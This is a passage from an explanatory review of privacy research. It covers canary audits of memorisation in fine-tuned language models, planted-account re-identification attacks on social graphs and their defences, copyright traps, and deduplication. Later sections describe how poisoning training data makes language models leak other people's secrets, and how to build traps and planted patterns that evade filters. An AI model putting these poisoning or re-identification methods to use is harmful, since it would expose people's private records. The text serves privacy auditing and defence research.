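The codes were equally random in every case, but the median exposure varied with how the screenshot showed them. When it showed the code with blocks of characters reversed, the median was between 1.2 and 1.9, close to the result for a plainly visible code. Moving every letter and digit four places along gave 3.05, and also reversing all eight characters gave 8.76. When the code was redacted, the median was at its maximum of 14.29.

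Interference from other canaries, added eight or 16 times each, also raised the median exposure of redacted codes that appeared only once, from 4.11 to 6.99.

### From ordinary text to random tokens

To find out how random a canary should be, Mitchell and colleagues used the *temperature* setting. A model generates text by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. The temperature *T* changes these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these become 0.75 and 0.25 at *T* = 2, and about 0.68 and 0.32 at *T* = 3. As *T* rises further, all tokens approach the same probability, so uniformly random tokens are the extreme case.

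The researchers asked Gemma 3 for realistic e-mails from an American energy company around the year 2000, with enough detail to make each one unique. They generated the e-mails at temperatures from 0.8 to 3 and used the first 60 tokens of each. At 0.8, an e-mail might be a believable note about a late propane delivery. At 2, it starts normally and then turns into unrelated words, and at 3 it is mostly fragments from many languages.

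They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for one pass through about 466,000 training examples, mostly Enron e-mails. They used *LoRA*, which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only small added matrices called adapters. The adapters' *rank* determines how many parameters they add and limits how much they can change the model. The main experiments used rank 64.

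Each of the 3,000 canaries of a given type appeared one, three, ten or 30 times in place of ordinary e-mails. At ten repetitions, the canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. Besides the generated e-mails, the canary types were real Enron e-mails, random tokens, a template filled with invented personal details, pairs of rare tokens repeated 30 times, and a mixture of real and generated text.

μ measures how well the experiment's score, the change in a canary's log-likelihood, separated inserted canaries from controls. It is the distance between the centres of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that are as hard to tell apart as the scores of the two groups. A μ of 0 means the test does no better than chance. At a μ of 1.35, it can reach a true positive rate of 75% with a false positive rate of 25%. The highest value this experiment could give was 7.17.

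To test reconstruction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and had it generate the last ten, taking the most likely token each time. They counted the completions that came within a few edits of the original and subtracted the same count for the controls.

High temperatures gave the strongest membership signal at every number of repetitions. Canaries generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 worked better for reconstruction than all other types. Random tokens gave a weaker membership signal than high-temperature text unless each canary appeared 30 times.

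Surprising text leaves more room for a membership signal, but reconstruction works better on text that was fairly likely before training. If training raises a token's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/10, its log-likelihood rises by 6.6 bits, whereas a token that starts at 1/2 can gain at most one bit. However, a token with a probability of 1/10 is probably still not the most likely one, so it will usually be missing from the completion.

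Random tokens did not give the strongest membership signal at low repetitions, although by this reasoning they should have, since they have the most room to improve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is because random tokens lack structure. Text generated at *T* = 3 may look random, but each token still depends to some extent on those before it, which gives the model a pattern to learn.

### The size of the adapter

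Mitchell and colleagues tested this explanation on the smaller Gemma 3 1B by varying the adapter rank, with ten repetitions of each canary. At rank 4, the best temperatures for membership inference were 0.8 and 1.0. The best temperature rose to 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. When they trained all the model's parameters instead, every temperature above 1 gave the maximum μ, and so did random tokens.

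A model can memorise random tokens if training can change enough of its parameters. A small adapter has less capacity, and it memorises text that resembles the model's earlier training data better than it memorises random tokens.

Similar evidence comes from ordinary records. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model Pythia 1B on German Wikipedia and on chat dialogues, both unlike the mainly English text of its original training. They measured leakage by the *AUC*, the probability that a record from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance. With differential privacy at ε = 8, their strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.64 against LoRA and 0.77 against full fine-tuning.

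But the number of trained parameters can't be the whole explanation. Training only the last layer, with about 100 million parameters, gave an AUC of 0.87, which is worse than training all one billion.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflicting result. When the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B with rank-4 adapters, canaries became steadily easier to detect as they became less predictable, all the way up to random tokens. The team inserted about 500 canaries per model, a sixth as many as Mitchell and colleagues, so the adapters had less to memorise. They also compared each canary's score with its scores under four other models, two of which had been trained on it, which may detect fainter traces. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which accounts for the difference.

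The choice of canary can determine whether an audit finds a problem. Mitchell and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B with the clipping and noise of DP-SGD, but with so little noise that the mathematical guarantee was practically worthless. When they inserted each canary only once, some of the generated e-mails gave a μ above 1.35. Random tokens, real e-mails and all the other types stayed below that, so an auditor who used only those could have concluded that the noise was sufficient.

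Very random canaries can also damage the model. Fine-tuning on many repetitions of e-mails generated at a temperature of 2 or more made the model worse at predicting real e-mails. That is a drawback for an auditor who wants to test the same model that the developer will deploy.

### When only generated text is released

A data holder may keep the fine-tuned model private, use it to write artificial e-mails or reviews, and release only those. An auditor then has to find traces of the canary in text the model wrote in response to ordinary requests. This is possible only if the model learned the canary and what it learned affects its normal output.

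Meeus and colleagues studied this with short movie reviews and news articles. They inserted each canary 12 times, generated as much artificial text as there was real text, and tested for the canaries in both the model and the artificial text. Their best test of the artificial text estimates the canary's probability from how often each pair of adjacent words occurs, then compares this estimate with those based on text from the four other models. The table shows the AUC for two kinds of canary, real text and unusual generated text.

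| Canary | AUC with the model | AUC with only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Real movie reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Unusual text, among movie reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Real news articles | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual text, among news articles | 0.996 | 0.654 |

In both datasets, unusual canaries were easier to detect in the model but harder to detect in its output. The comparison for reviews is not exact, because the real reviews had 30 words and the other canaries had 50. As the researchers made the canaries even less predictable, detection from the output fell towards chance. A model asked for a movie review is unlikely to produce a string of random words, however well it has memorised them.

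The canaries needed about 8 to 16 times as many repetitions to be as detectable in the generated text as in the model. When a canary was in the training data, an average of 4.9 of its four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the generated reviews, only slightly more than the 4.1 that appeared when it was not. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case.

Meeus and colleagues propose a canary that starts with real text and ends with unusual text. The familiar opening makes the model more likely to write something similar, and the unusual ending is easier to memorise. In the movie reviews, a 30-word real opening raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.760, with the canary's overall predictability held fixed. In the news articles, the best opening was 20 words long and raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.716.

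*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private artificial data, describes this design as a remedy for the weakness of standard canaries but does not mention that the gains were uneven. At a 1% false positive rate, entirely real reviews gave the highest true positive rate among the movie reviews, while canaries with no real opening gave the highest among the news articles.

Mitchell and colleagues used a more sensitive test. They generated 100,000 e-mails from their fine-tuned model, fine-tuned a second copy of the original Gemma 3 on them, and audited this second model for the original canaries. The second model can accumulate many small shifts in wording across the whole collection that counts of word pairs would miss.

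| Canary | μ, 10 repetitions | True positive rate at 1% false positives, 10 repetitions | μ, 3 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, *T* = 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 0.70 |
| Generated, *T* = 1.5 | 2.21 | 20.8% | 0.57 |
| Generated, *T* = 2 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 0.36 |
| Generated, *T* = 3 | 2.52 | 24.3% | 0.26 |
| Real opening, unusual ending | 2.04 | 17.2% | 0.39 |
| Real e-mails | 1.45 | 12.3% | not tested |
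| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% | not tested |

When each canary appeared ten times, text generated at *T* = 3 left a strong trace in the artificial e-mails, while random tokens left very little. When each appeared only three times, the order of the temperatures was nearly reversed, and the most ordinary text gave the best signal. Canaries could also be reconstructed from the artificial e-mails, and this worked best for those generated at *T* = 0.8.

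Counting word pairs in the same e-mails gave a μ of at most 0.27 for any type of canary. Mitchell and colleagues ran this test without the additional models that Meeus and colleagues used, which made it weaker. The failure of unusual canaries in the earlier experiments may therefore be partly due to the test. Even with the better test, canaries were much harder to detect in the e-mails than in the model that generated them.

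### Coincidence and learning

The argument about chance matches applies to canaries as well as graphs, because it depends only on the planter's random draws. The graph attacker needs only enough randomness to rule out such matches, because the release copies the pattern whatever it looks like. Training is not guaranteed to preserve a canary, and the best level of randomness for one changed with the adapter's rank, the number of repetitions and the kind of attack. An auditor who has ruled out chance matches should therefore try canaries at several temperatures, including some close to ordinary text, before relying on a low score.

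## Can the data holder find or destroy the signature before release?

The attacks described so far assume that the data holder removes the names from a graph and keeps every link. A data holder who suspected an attack could instead look for the planted accounts and delete them, or change some links to try to spoil the pattern. Language-model developers have similar options because they routinely clean their training data.

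### Looking for planted accounts

The data holder can't run the attacker's search, which requires the private record of links and degrees, so it could find the planted accounts only if they stood out in some other way. To check whether they would on LiveJournal, Backstrom and colleagues took every user with at least seven links, together with that user's six best-connected contacts, and counted the links within each group of seven. More than 90% of the groups had at least 11 of the 21 possible links.

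Planted groups are about as dense as ordinary ones. Both kinds have six guaranteed links, which run along the attacker's path in a planted group and between the user and the six contacts in an ordinary one. Coin flips decide the other 15 possible links in a planted group, so it has at least 11 links if five or more flips come up heads, which happens 94% of the time. Backstrom and colleagues add that almost all the ordinary groups were about as well connected to the rest of the network, and that it is hard for any property of only seven accounts to look statistically unusual.

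They call these findings "indications", and the evidence supports no stronger claim because it covers only two of the many properties a data holder could examine. The comparison groups consisted of popular users, while the planted accounts have ordinary degrees, and dense groups of ordinary users may be rarer than dense groups of popular ones. An attacker's targets may also have nothing in common, unlike a real person's contacts, who often know one another. The data holder also has information that the released graph leaves out, such as who contacted whom. An account that has written to 15 people and heard from none of them may look suspicious even if its position in the graph looks normal.

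The isolated cluster that the cut-based attack creates is easier to spot. In the earlier example of 12 accounts and three targets, it has about 33 internal links and only three links to accounts outside it. The data holder can look for such clusters without the attacker's record by computing the same Gomory–Hu tree.

Social networks also look for fake accounts for other reasons, such as spam. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a common family of methods, which assume that few links connect fake accounts to honest users. They spread trust from known honest accounts along short random walks, which seldom cross into the fake region. The walk-based attack violates this assumption, although the cut-based attack fits it well. In the LiveJournal experiment with the walk-based attack, the seven planted accounts together had an average of 105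 or 280 outside links, depending on the range of degrees, and only 13 or 14 links among themselves.

According to Mauw and colleagues, even near-optimal defences of this type aim only to limit fake accounts to about log *n*. That would be about 22 in a network of LiveJournal's size, so seven fake accounts could remain. Knowing which users refuse contact requests from fake accounts may help. In *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) improved several detectors by finding this out first. But Estrada-Moreno and colleagues wrote the same year that data holders have no reliable way to detect an attacker's accounts.

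### Changing some of the links

A data holder who can't find the planted accounts can still disrupt the attacker's search for them by adding links. The original search accepts only exact matches, so a single new link between two planted accounts makes it fail. A new link between a planted account and a stranger also makes the planted account fail the degree test.

Seven planted accounts with outside degrees from 10 to 20 have about 119 links in total. If LiveJournal's data holder had deleted 1% of the network's links at random and added the same number between random pairs of users, these accounts would have lost one or two links and gained two or three. The chance that none of their links changed is about 3%. An account that lost one link and gained another would keep its degree, but all seven degrees would stay the same only if losses and gains cancelled out in every account that changed.

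Several early studies found that small changes of this kind stopped the attack, and many researchers concluded that active attacks were a negligible threat. Mauw and colleagues argued in 2018 that these studies had exposed a weakness in one search method, not in the general strategy. Their robust attack keeps the planted subgraph of the walk-based attack and changes three other parts of the attack.

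The attacker chooses fingerprints that are far apart. The distance between two fingerprints is the number of planted accounts in one but not the other. In the earlier example with three planted accounts, target E had the fingerprint {2, 3} and target F had {1}, so their distance is 3. Suppose the data holder's changes turn these into {2} and {1, 2}. The recorded fingerprint {2, 3} is at distance 1 from {2} and distance 2 from {1, 2}, so the attacker still identifies E correctly. Mauw and colleagues prove that the attacker identifies every target correctly if the attacker has found the planted accounts and each fingerprint has changed by less than half the smallest distance between any two fingerprints.

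Spacing the fingerprints further apart reduces the number of possible targets. Three accounts have seven possible fingerprints, but at most four can all be at least 2 apart, and only two can be 3 apart.

The search for the planted accounts also tolerates discrepancies, where before it rejected a candidate at the first one. It scores each candidate by counting the internal links that differ from the record and adding the differences in the number of outside links. A candidate with two internal links missing and two extra outside links scores 4. The search drops candidates that score above a set limit and keeps those with the lowest score. Finally, the attacker assigns each target to the node with the most similar fingerprint.

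### How much noise the robust attack survives

Mauw and colleagues tested both attacks on random graphs of 200 nodes, with eight planted accounts. They generated 10,000 graphs at each of several densities, starting at 5% of all possible links. They altered each graph in six ways. Three were published anonymisation methods, and the other three *flipped* 1%, 5% or 10% of all pairs of nodes at random, removing the link if the pair had one and adding a link if it didn't.

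Flipping 1% of the pairs stopped the original attack, but the robust attack still succeeded with a probability of about 0.6. It performed acceptably even when 5% were flipped, and none of the three anonymisation methods stopped it. The formal guarantees of those methods did not cover an attacker with eight accounts, so they had worked against the original attack only because they happened to disturb the pattern.

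These percentages do not carry over to a large network. In a test graph with the planted accounts included, 1% of all pairs is 215 flips, and the sparsest graphs started with only about 1,000 links. LiveJournal has nearly ten trillion pairs of users and 77 million links. Flipping 1% of those pairs would add more than 1,200 false links for every real one, making the graph useless. A data holder with a real network can therefore flip only a far smaller share of pairs, which helps the attacker.

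However, a large network also contains more candidates that match by chance, and a search that tolerates errors accepts more of them. The earlier estimate for LiveJournal was about 0.001 false matches for seven accounts. If the search accepted any degree within one of the recorded value, about three times as many nodes would pass each of the seven degree tests. The expected number of false matches would rise by a factor of 3<sup>7</sup>, or about 2,200, to between two and three. An eighth account, with its six extra coin flips, would reduce the number to about 0.03. An attacker who expects a noisy release therefore needs a pattern with more coin flips, which means more accounts to conceal.

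Data holders who publish updated graphs give the attacker more information. *Active Re-identification Attacks on Periodically Released Dynamic Social Graphs* (Chen, Këpuska and colleagues, 2019) studies a network that releases periodic snapshots and gives each user the same random label every time, so that researchers can follow changes. The attacker can then also use the dates when the planted accounts first appeared. This attack succeeded more than twice as often as repeated use of the robust attack and ran almost ten times as fast.

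### Giving every node a double

Random changes make the attacker's task harder but offer no guarantee unless the data holder calibrates them for differential privacy. In 2020, Mauw and colleagues proposed a defence with a different kind of guarantee. Earlier methods with formal guarantees had protected only against attackers with one or two planted accounts. Those methods tried to give several people the same distances to any set of planted accounts, but a change that makes someone's distances to one set match other people's tends to make their distances to another set unique.

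The 2020 defence uses the symmetry that the attacker tries to avoid. A graph is *k-symmetric* if every node has at least *k* − 1 doubles, other nodes that could take its place in some rearrangement that keeps all the links intact. Any pattern that leads the attacker to a target then leads equally well to each of its doubles. If the attacker has no reason to prefer one of several identical patterns, the probability of identifying the target is at most 1/*k*, however many accounts the attacker has planted.

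An existing algorithm called K-Match produces such graphs. It arranges the nodes in a table with *k* columns, adding dummy nodes if needed to fill the last row, and then copies every link across the columns. Suppose *k* = 2, with Ben and Nina in one row and Carla and Omar in another. If Ben and Carla have a link, the algorithm links Nina and Omar too. If Ben and Omar have a link, it also links Nina and Carla.

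Mauw and colleagues tested K-Match against the robust attack with *k* set to 2, 5 and 8. They again used graphs of 200 nodes and eight planted accounts, but this time, in half the experiment, a few nodes had very many links, as in many real networks. K-Match consistently stopped the attack and was far more effective than the strongest earlier method.

K-Match distorts the graph. It never removes a link and can add up to *k* − 1 copies of each original link, so most people appear to have more contacts than they do. The ranking of nodes by degree changed little in the tests. The *clustering coefficient*, which measures how often two contacts of the same person know each other, changed more than under the earlier method. Researchers studying how tightly groups cluster would get misleading results.

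A data holder can satisfy *k*-symmetry and still reveal something about the targets' ties. The guarantee limits how well the attacker can identify a node, but the original purpose of the attack was to learn who knows whom. Suppose the search finds two equally good matches, one leading to Ben and Carla and the other to their doubles, Nina and Omar. The attacker can't tell which node is Ben, but K-Match ensures that either both pairs have a link or neither does. If neither does, the attacker learns that Ben and Carla have no tie, because K-Match only adds links. If both do, the link between Ben and Carla may be real or a copy.

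### Traps in published text

Data holders sometimes plant signatures themselves. In *graph watermarking*, as Mauw and colleagues (2018) describe it, the owner of a graph hides a small subgraph in the released copy so that they can recognise the copy later. The owner's task is easier than the attacker's because the owner can see the whole graph while designing the pattern.

Mapmakers have long added streets that did not exist, and dictionary editors have added made-up words, so that they could recognise copies of their work. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to training data. A *copyright trap* is a canary that a writer puts into a published text, without the developer's help, to find out whether a model was later trained on that text.

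The researchers worked with the team that was training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on three trillion tokens of English, French and computer code. They put one trap into each of 7,500 out-of-copyright books. Another model, Llama 2 7B, generated most of the traps at various temperatures. Each trap was 25, 50 or 100 tokens long and appeared between one and 1,000 times in its book. The team trained CroissantLLM on every book twice.

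To test for a trap, the researchers divided CroissantLLM's loss on it by Llama 2's loss and compared this ratio with the ratios for similar passages they had kept out of training. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
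| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest and most frequent traps left a clear trace. Without traps, two existing methods for detecting whole books did barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, so the traps made some books detectable that otherwise were not. But an AUC of 0.748 means that a control looks more like training data than a real trap does about one time in four. One trap would therefore give a single author only weak evidence, though a publisher with hundreds could draw a firmer conclusion.

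The traps also took up a lot of space. A thousand copies of a 100-token passage make 100,000 tokens, and the average book in the collection had 98,000. Meeus and colleagues accept that this may be impractical for book authors but consider it feasible for online publishers, who can spread the copies over many pages in text that web crawlers collect and readers do not see.

Less predictable traps were easier to detect. For 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Canary audits also found that surprising text gives a stronger membership signal, which is a problem for anyone who needs to keep a trap hidden.

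### Removing duplicates

Developers remove repeated text because it wastes computing time and encourages memorisation. Some methods compare whole documents and discard near-copies. Others find any string of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once anywhere in the data and delete the repeats. A 100-token trap with 1,000 identical copies would survive the document comparison, because the books around the copies differ, but the string search could reduce it to a single copy. In the CroissantLLM experiment, one copy gave an AUC of at most 0.55.

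Meeus and colleagues thought this threat was limited, because searching terabytes of text for repeated strings takes a lot of computation and most developers compare only whole documents. Some developers have nevertheless run such a search on large public datasets, including RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400.

The effect of removing duplicates on memorisation in general is uncertain. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting repeated strings reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports only a slight reduction in the Pythia models, which were trained both with and without duplicates. The version without duplicates went through its data one and a half times, which may have offset some of the benefit.

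The same Imperial College team then tried traps whose copies are not identical. In the 2024 version of *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a 100-token trap. They replaced a few tokens in every copy but one, then tested for the unaltered copy.

| Copies of the trap | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 identical copies | 0.90 |
| 10 copies, 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
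| 10 copies, 32 tokens replaced in each | 0.68 |
| 1 copy | 0.59 |

Replacing four tokens hardly weakened the trace, but it broke up the repeated text. When the researchers spaced the replacements evenly, the longest string any two copies shared averaged 41 tokens, below the usual threshold of 50, and the AUC was still 0.86.

### Memory for near-copies

A larger study by the same three researchers, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), shows that this is a general property of language models. They measured how much a near-copy counts compared with an exact one. They continued training four models, from EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, on data containing 100-token canaries and altered copies of them. For each type of alteration, they calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC.

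A copy with ten of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and a copy with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting tokens mattered less than replacing them. When the researchers cut a copy into pieces of 20 tokens and put ten random tokens between the pieces, it counted for 0.70 in the EleutherAI model. When they scattered the pieces over the training data, the figure fell to 0.48, so the model had learned some of the connections between the pieces despite the random tokens.

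A paraphrase helps the model memorise the original mainly through the tokens they share, and preserving the meaning makes little difference.

Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a public training dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. Passages that still had 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 3,000 further copies that differed by at most ten edits. If each near-copy adds 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, 3,000 of them have the effect of 1,800 exact copies. Deleting every exact repeat would then leave most of the effect on memorisation in place. This extrapolation is rough because the researchers measured the effect of near-copies using far fewer of them.

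Exact matching therefore fails for the attacker in a social graph and for the developer in training data. The attacker searches for an exact pattern, which the data holder can disrupt by changing a few links. The developer searches for exact repeats, so the writer can avoid detection by changing a few words. These changes do little harm to the writer's own test, which compares losses, because training on a partly altered trap still lowers the model's loss on the original.

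### Filters for quality

Developers also filter out text that looks like rubbish, such as pages full of special characters or passages that a small language model scores as very unlikely. Meeus and colleagues report that such rule-based and likelihood filters did not affect their traps. The two years of work on traps so far have concentrated on cleaning methods that developers use for other reasons. Shilov and colleagues concede that someone who set out to remove traps could probably do so.

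Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested both situations. They added three kinds of signature to ten million tokens of ordinary training text:

- ten copies of a random string of ten characters
- 25 copies of the same 100-token passage of English
- 25 different passages, also of 100 tokens, about an invented dish called Heritage Pie, which supposedly comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya.

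A search for repeated strings removed about half the identical passages. It missed the random strings because they were too short, and it missed the passages about the Heritage Pie because the longest phrase they shared was "The Heritage Pie is a". A comparison of whole documents detected none of these three kinds of text.

The researchers then built a filter specifically for finding signatures. It records how often each short sequence of tokens occurs and how hard the sequence is for another language model to predict. Random strings and repeated passages stood out clearly, because text that is both frequent and hard to predict is rare. The passages about the pie looked like the rest of the data, so a developer removing them with this filter would also have to discard much of the ordinary text.

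Cui and colleagues test whether a model has learned the invented facts by comparing its loss on the planted version with its loss on 1,000 variants, in which the pie might come from France and contain turkey. The variants serve the same purpose as control canaries. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the result was statistically significant with at least 256 passages. When there were few passages, more varied ones produced a weaker signal.

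The signature also survived further training. The researchers added 1,000 longer passages to the continued training of OLMo-7B, then fine-tuned the model to answer trivia questions. Before fine-tuning, its loss on the true facts was 5.4 standard deviations below the average for the variants, and afterwards it was 4.6 below. When asked about the pie, the fine-tuned model gave the right details 76.5% of the time, so a writer could run this test on a model that returns only text.

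Like the seven accounts on LiveJournal, the passages about the pie were hard to find by the particular measures the researchers tried. But all the passages name a dish that no other source mentions, and a developer might notice hundreds of pages on one website describing it. Cui and colleagues did not test a filter that looks for this pattern. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) proposes a method that adds no foreign material. The writer rewords part of a text before publishing it, and a statistical test later checks whether a model has trained on that wording.

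### Concealment and recovery

For both graph attackers and writers, what makes a signature easier to recover also tends to make it easier to find. An attacker who expects noise needs to plant more accounts, any of which the network's operator might notice. A writer gets a stronger trace from traps that are long, surprising and frequently repeated, but those are the ones that the filter built by Cui and colleagues finds. Invented facts are harder to find, but they take hundreds of passages to work.

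An auditor who works with the developer has no such conflict. Wei and colleagues were training the Hubble models themselves, so they inserted their book passages and biographies openly. Such an auditor can repeat the same sixty random tokens exactly and add them after all the cleaning, so that no filter can remove them.

Canaries added after the data is cleaned test only the training procedure. If the developer removes exact duplicates from real data, ten identical canaries may overstate how much the model memorises a customer's record that appears ten times in the raw data, because cleaning might have reduced those ten copies to one. But if the record appears in ten slightly different e-mails, cleaning may leave them all in place, and the canary result would be more accurate. To include the effect of cleaning, an auditor has to add the canaries to the raw data and count how many survive.

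## Does finding the signature expose anyone else?

A planted subgraph exposes other people because the attacker has linked it to them. Backstrom and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds the planted accounts learns which targets know one another and how many contacts each has.

The attack can expose bystanders too. In the earlier example with five accounts and three targets, four of the accounts are also each linked to a different stranger. Each stranger is the only outsider linked to that account and none of the other four, so an attacker who finds the five accounts can identify seven people, the three targets and the four strangers.

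Suppose the attacker had linked the five accounts only to one another. The attacker could still recognise the pattern in the released graph, but would learn nothing about anyone from it.

A canary is like this unattached group of accounts. An auditor who finds that a model ranks 281265017 first among a billion numbers has recovered a number they chose themselves, and it does not lead to any customer's address or card number. Unlike a planted subgraph, which points to other people, a canary only stands in for their records, so the auditor has to infer that a model that leaks the canary may also leak real records like it.

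### From canaries to real records

Using canaries to estimate how many real records are exposed is safest when the canaries are a random sample of those records. Suppose a developer trains a model on 466,000 e-mails plus 3,000 canary e-mails drawn at random from the same source, and can reconstruct 30 of the canaries from the trained model. About 1% of the other e-mails, or 4,660, are probably just as easy to reconstruct, although the developer doesn't know which ones.

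Invented canaries do not allow this calculation. The auditor has to assume that they resemble the real records in every way that affects memorisation, including how unusual and how long the text is, and how often and when it appears in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the step from canaries to other training records "remains uncertain". Their experiments add two more factors: whether the input already contains the secret and which other canaries are in the data.

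Mitchell and colleagues came close to a direct test by using real Enron e-mails as one of their canary types. The real and generated e-mails were the same length and were repeated the same number of times, so any difference in leakage came from the text itself. The generated e-mails left a stronger trace, so an auditor who treated their score as typical would overstate the risk to employees' real e-mails.

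The real e-mails were not quite typical either, because the researchers kept only those whose first 60 tokens differed by at least ten edits from every passage of that length in the other e-mails. This would exclude most form letters and forwarded messages. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about text that recurs throughout a company's mail, which a model may memorise more strongly because it appears more often in the training data. The researchers also replaced the subject line of every canary with a zero.

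Other canaries in the same run can also make the risk look higher than it is. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on canaries that appeared between two and 64 times, even those that appeared only twice had exposure well above chance. In a second run, where every canary appeared twice, exposure was no better than chance, though that run also contained fewer canary appearances in total. An auditor who used only the first run might conclude that two appearances are enough to put a customer's record at risk.

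Canaries can also understate the risk. Earlier experiments showed that a model may not memorise a code that is visible in the input, or random tokens when the adapter is small. Meeus and colleagues found that very unusual canaries seldom reappear in generated text. Real records that differ from the canaries in these ways could still leak.

Even an accurate average detection rate hides large differences between records. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) ran a membership test on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 7% of randomly chosen training pictures. It detected 73% of the most vulnerable twentieth, but only 0.1% of the least vulnerable twentieth, which is no better than chance. The most vulnerable pictures tended to be outliers, such as a bird labelled as a cat.

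An auditor must therefore decide whose risk the canaries should represent. Mitchell and colleagues note that unusual canaries give a better estimate of the risk to the most identifiable records, while canaries that resemble the private data may do more to reassure users that data like theirs is safe.

### Planted examples that weaken other people's privacy

That reassurance may not hold if someone else can add to the training data. When Tramèr and colleagues planted four examples per target, the same test detected 43% of the pictures that had been least vulnerable, up from 0.1%.

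The attacker in this experiment already has a picture and wants to know whether it was in the training data. To find out, the attacker adds examples that contradict the picture's true label. These push the model towards the wrong label, so the original has a much larger effect if it is present. Adding correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would memorise the picture whether or not the original was there.

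For one picture, of a ship, the model's confidence in the label "ship" before the attack was between 99.98% and 100%, whether or not the picture was in the training data. With 16 planted examples, the confidence was at most 2.4% for models that had not trained on the original and between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore meant that the original was in the training data.

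The researchers applied the same idea to other kinds of data. The table compares their results with and without planted examples.

| What the attacker wants to learn | Measure | Nothing planted | With planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture was in the CIFAR-10 training data | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 7% | 59% |
| Whether a picture was in the CIFAR-100 training data | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 22% | 69% |
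| A person's stated gender in a demographic record | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 1% | 30% |
| A six-digit number in a text model's training data | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |

The attacker needed only eight planted examples per target for CIFAR-10, 16 for the demographic records and 64 for the six-digit number. Without them, the attack on the demographic records did worse than guessing a person's gender from general patterns in the population, so the attacker could learn little about individuals from the model until they interfered with its training data.

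For the last row of the table, the researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text. They used both kinds of plant, with a canary as the victim's secret and other passages to make the model reveal more about it and so make it easier to guess.

To cut the number of guesses from 9,018 to 230, an attacker must also be able to choose the text before the secret, as the designer of a form might. Planted passages alone raised the average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5. Combining the two methods raised it to 11.4 bits, still well short of the maximum of 19.9. In a further test, planting helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the secret.

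Tramèr and colleagues distinguish their attack, which increases leakage about other people's records, from privacy audits that use poisoned examples to measure how much a model leaks about those examples. They warn that audits with ordinary canaries may underestimate the leakage that even a small attack could cause. They suggest that audits designed for the worst case may be more accurate for most users, since an attacker can turn an ordinary record into an outlier.

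### Secrets the attacker has never seen

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and considerably stronger attack on language models. The attacker knows the form of a private record, such as an employee file with a social security number, but not the number itself. The attacker plants records that make the model assign lower probability to other numbers in that place. When the model then trains on the real record, it memorises the true number much more strongly than it otherwise would.

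In the most successful experiments, an attacker who controlled part of the training process extracted every secret from a language model. An attacker who could only add data recovered up to 86% of the secrets from language models and 83% from models that take both images and text. This attacker needed a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's to prepare the planted records.

The attack also worked in *federated learning*, where several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. One dishonest participant could recover secrets that only an honest participant held. Keeping records on separate computers therefore does not protect them if they are used to train a model that someone else can manipulate.

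Training with DP-SGD stopped the poisoned models from generating the secrets. But at noise levels that left the models useful, Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover secrets by comparing a model's losses on possible values. Differential privacy limits what any test of a model can reveal, so the result suggests that the guarantee was too weak to protect the secrets in those runs.

### Inferring links from a graph model

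The case of graph neural networks is closer to the original attack, because the private information is again whether two people know each other. A *graph neural network* makes predictions about each node from its own data and its neighbours' data. A social network might use one to predict each member's interests. The data holder keeps the graph private and lets outsiders see only the predictions.

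The model works in rounds. In each round, it combines each node's values with those of its neighbours, so information travels one link further. A person's data can therefore affect predictions for their contacts and, after more rounds, for their contacts' contacts.

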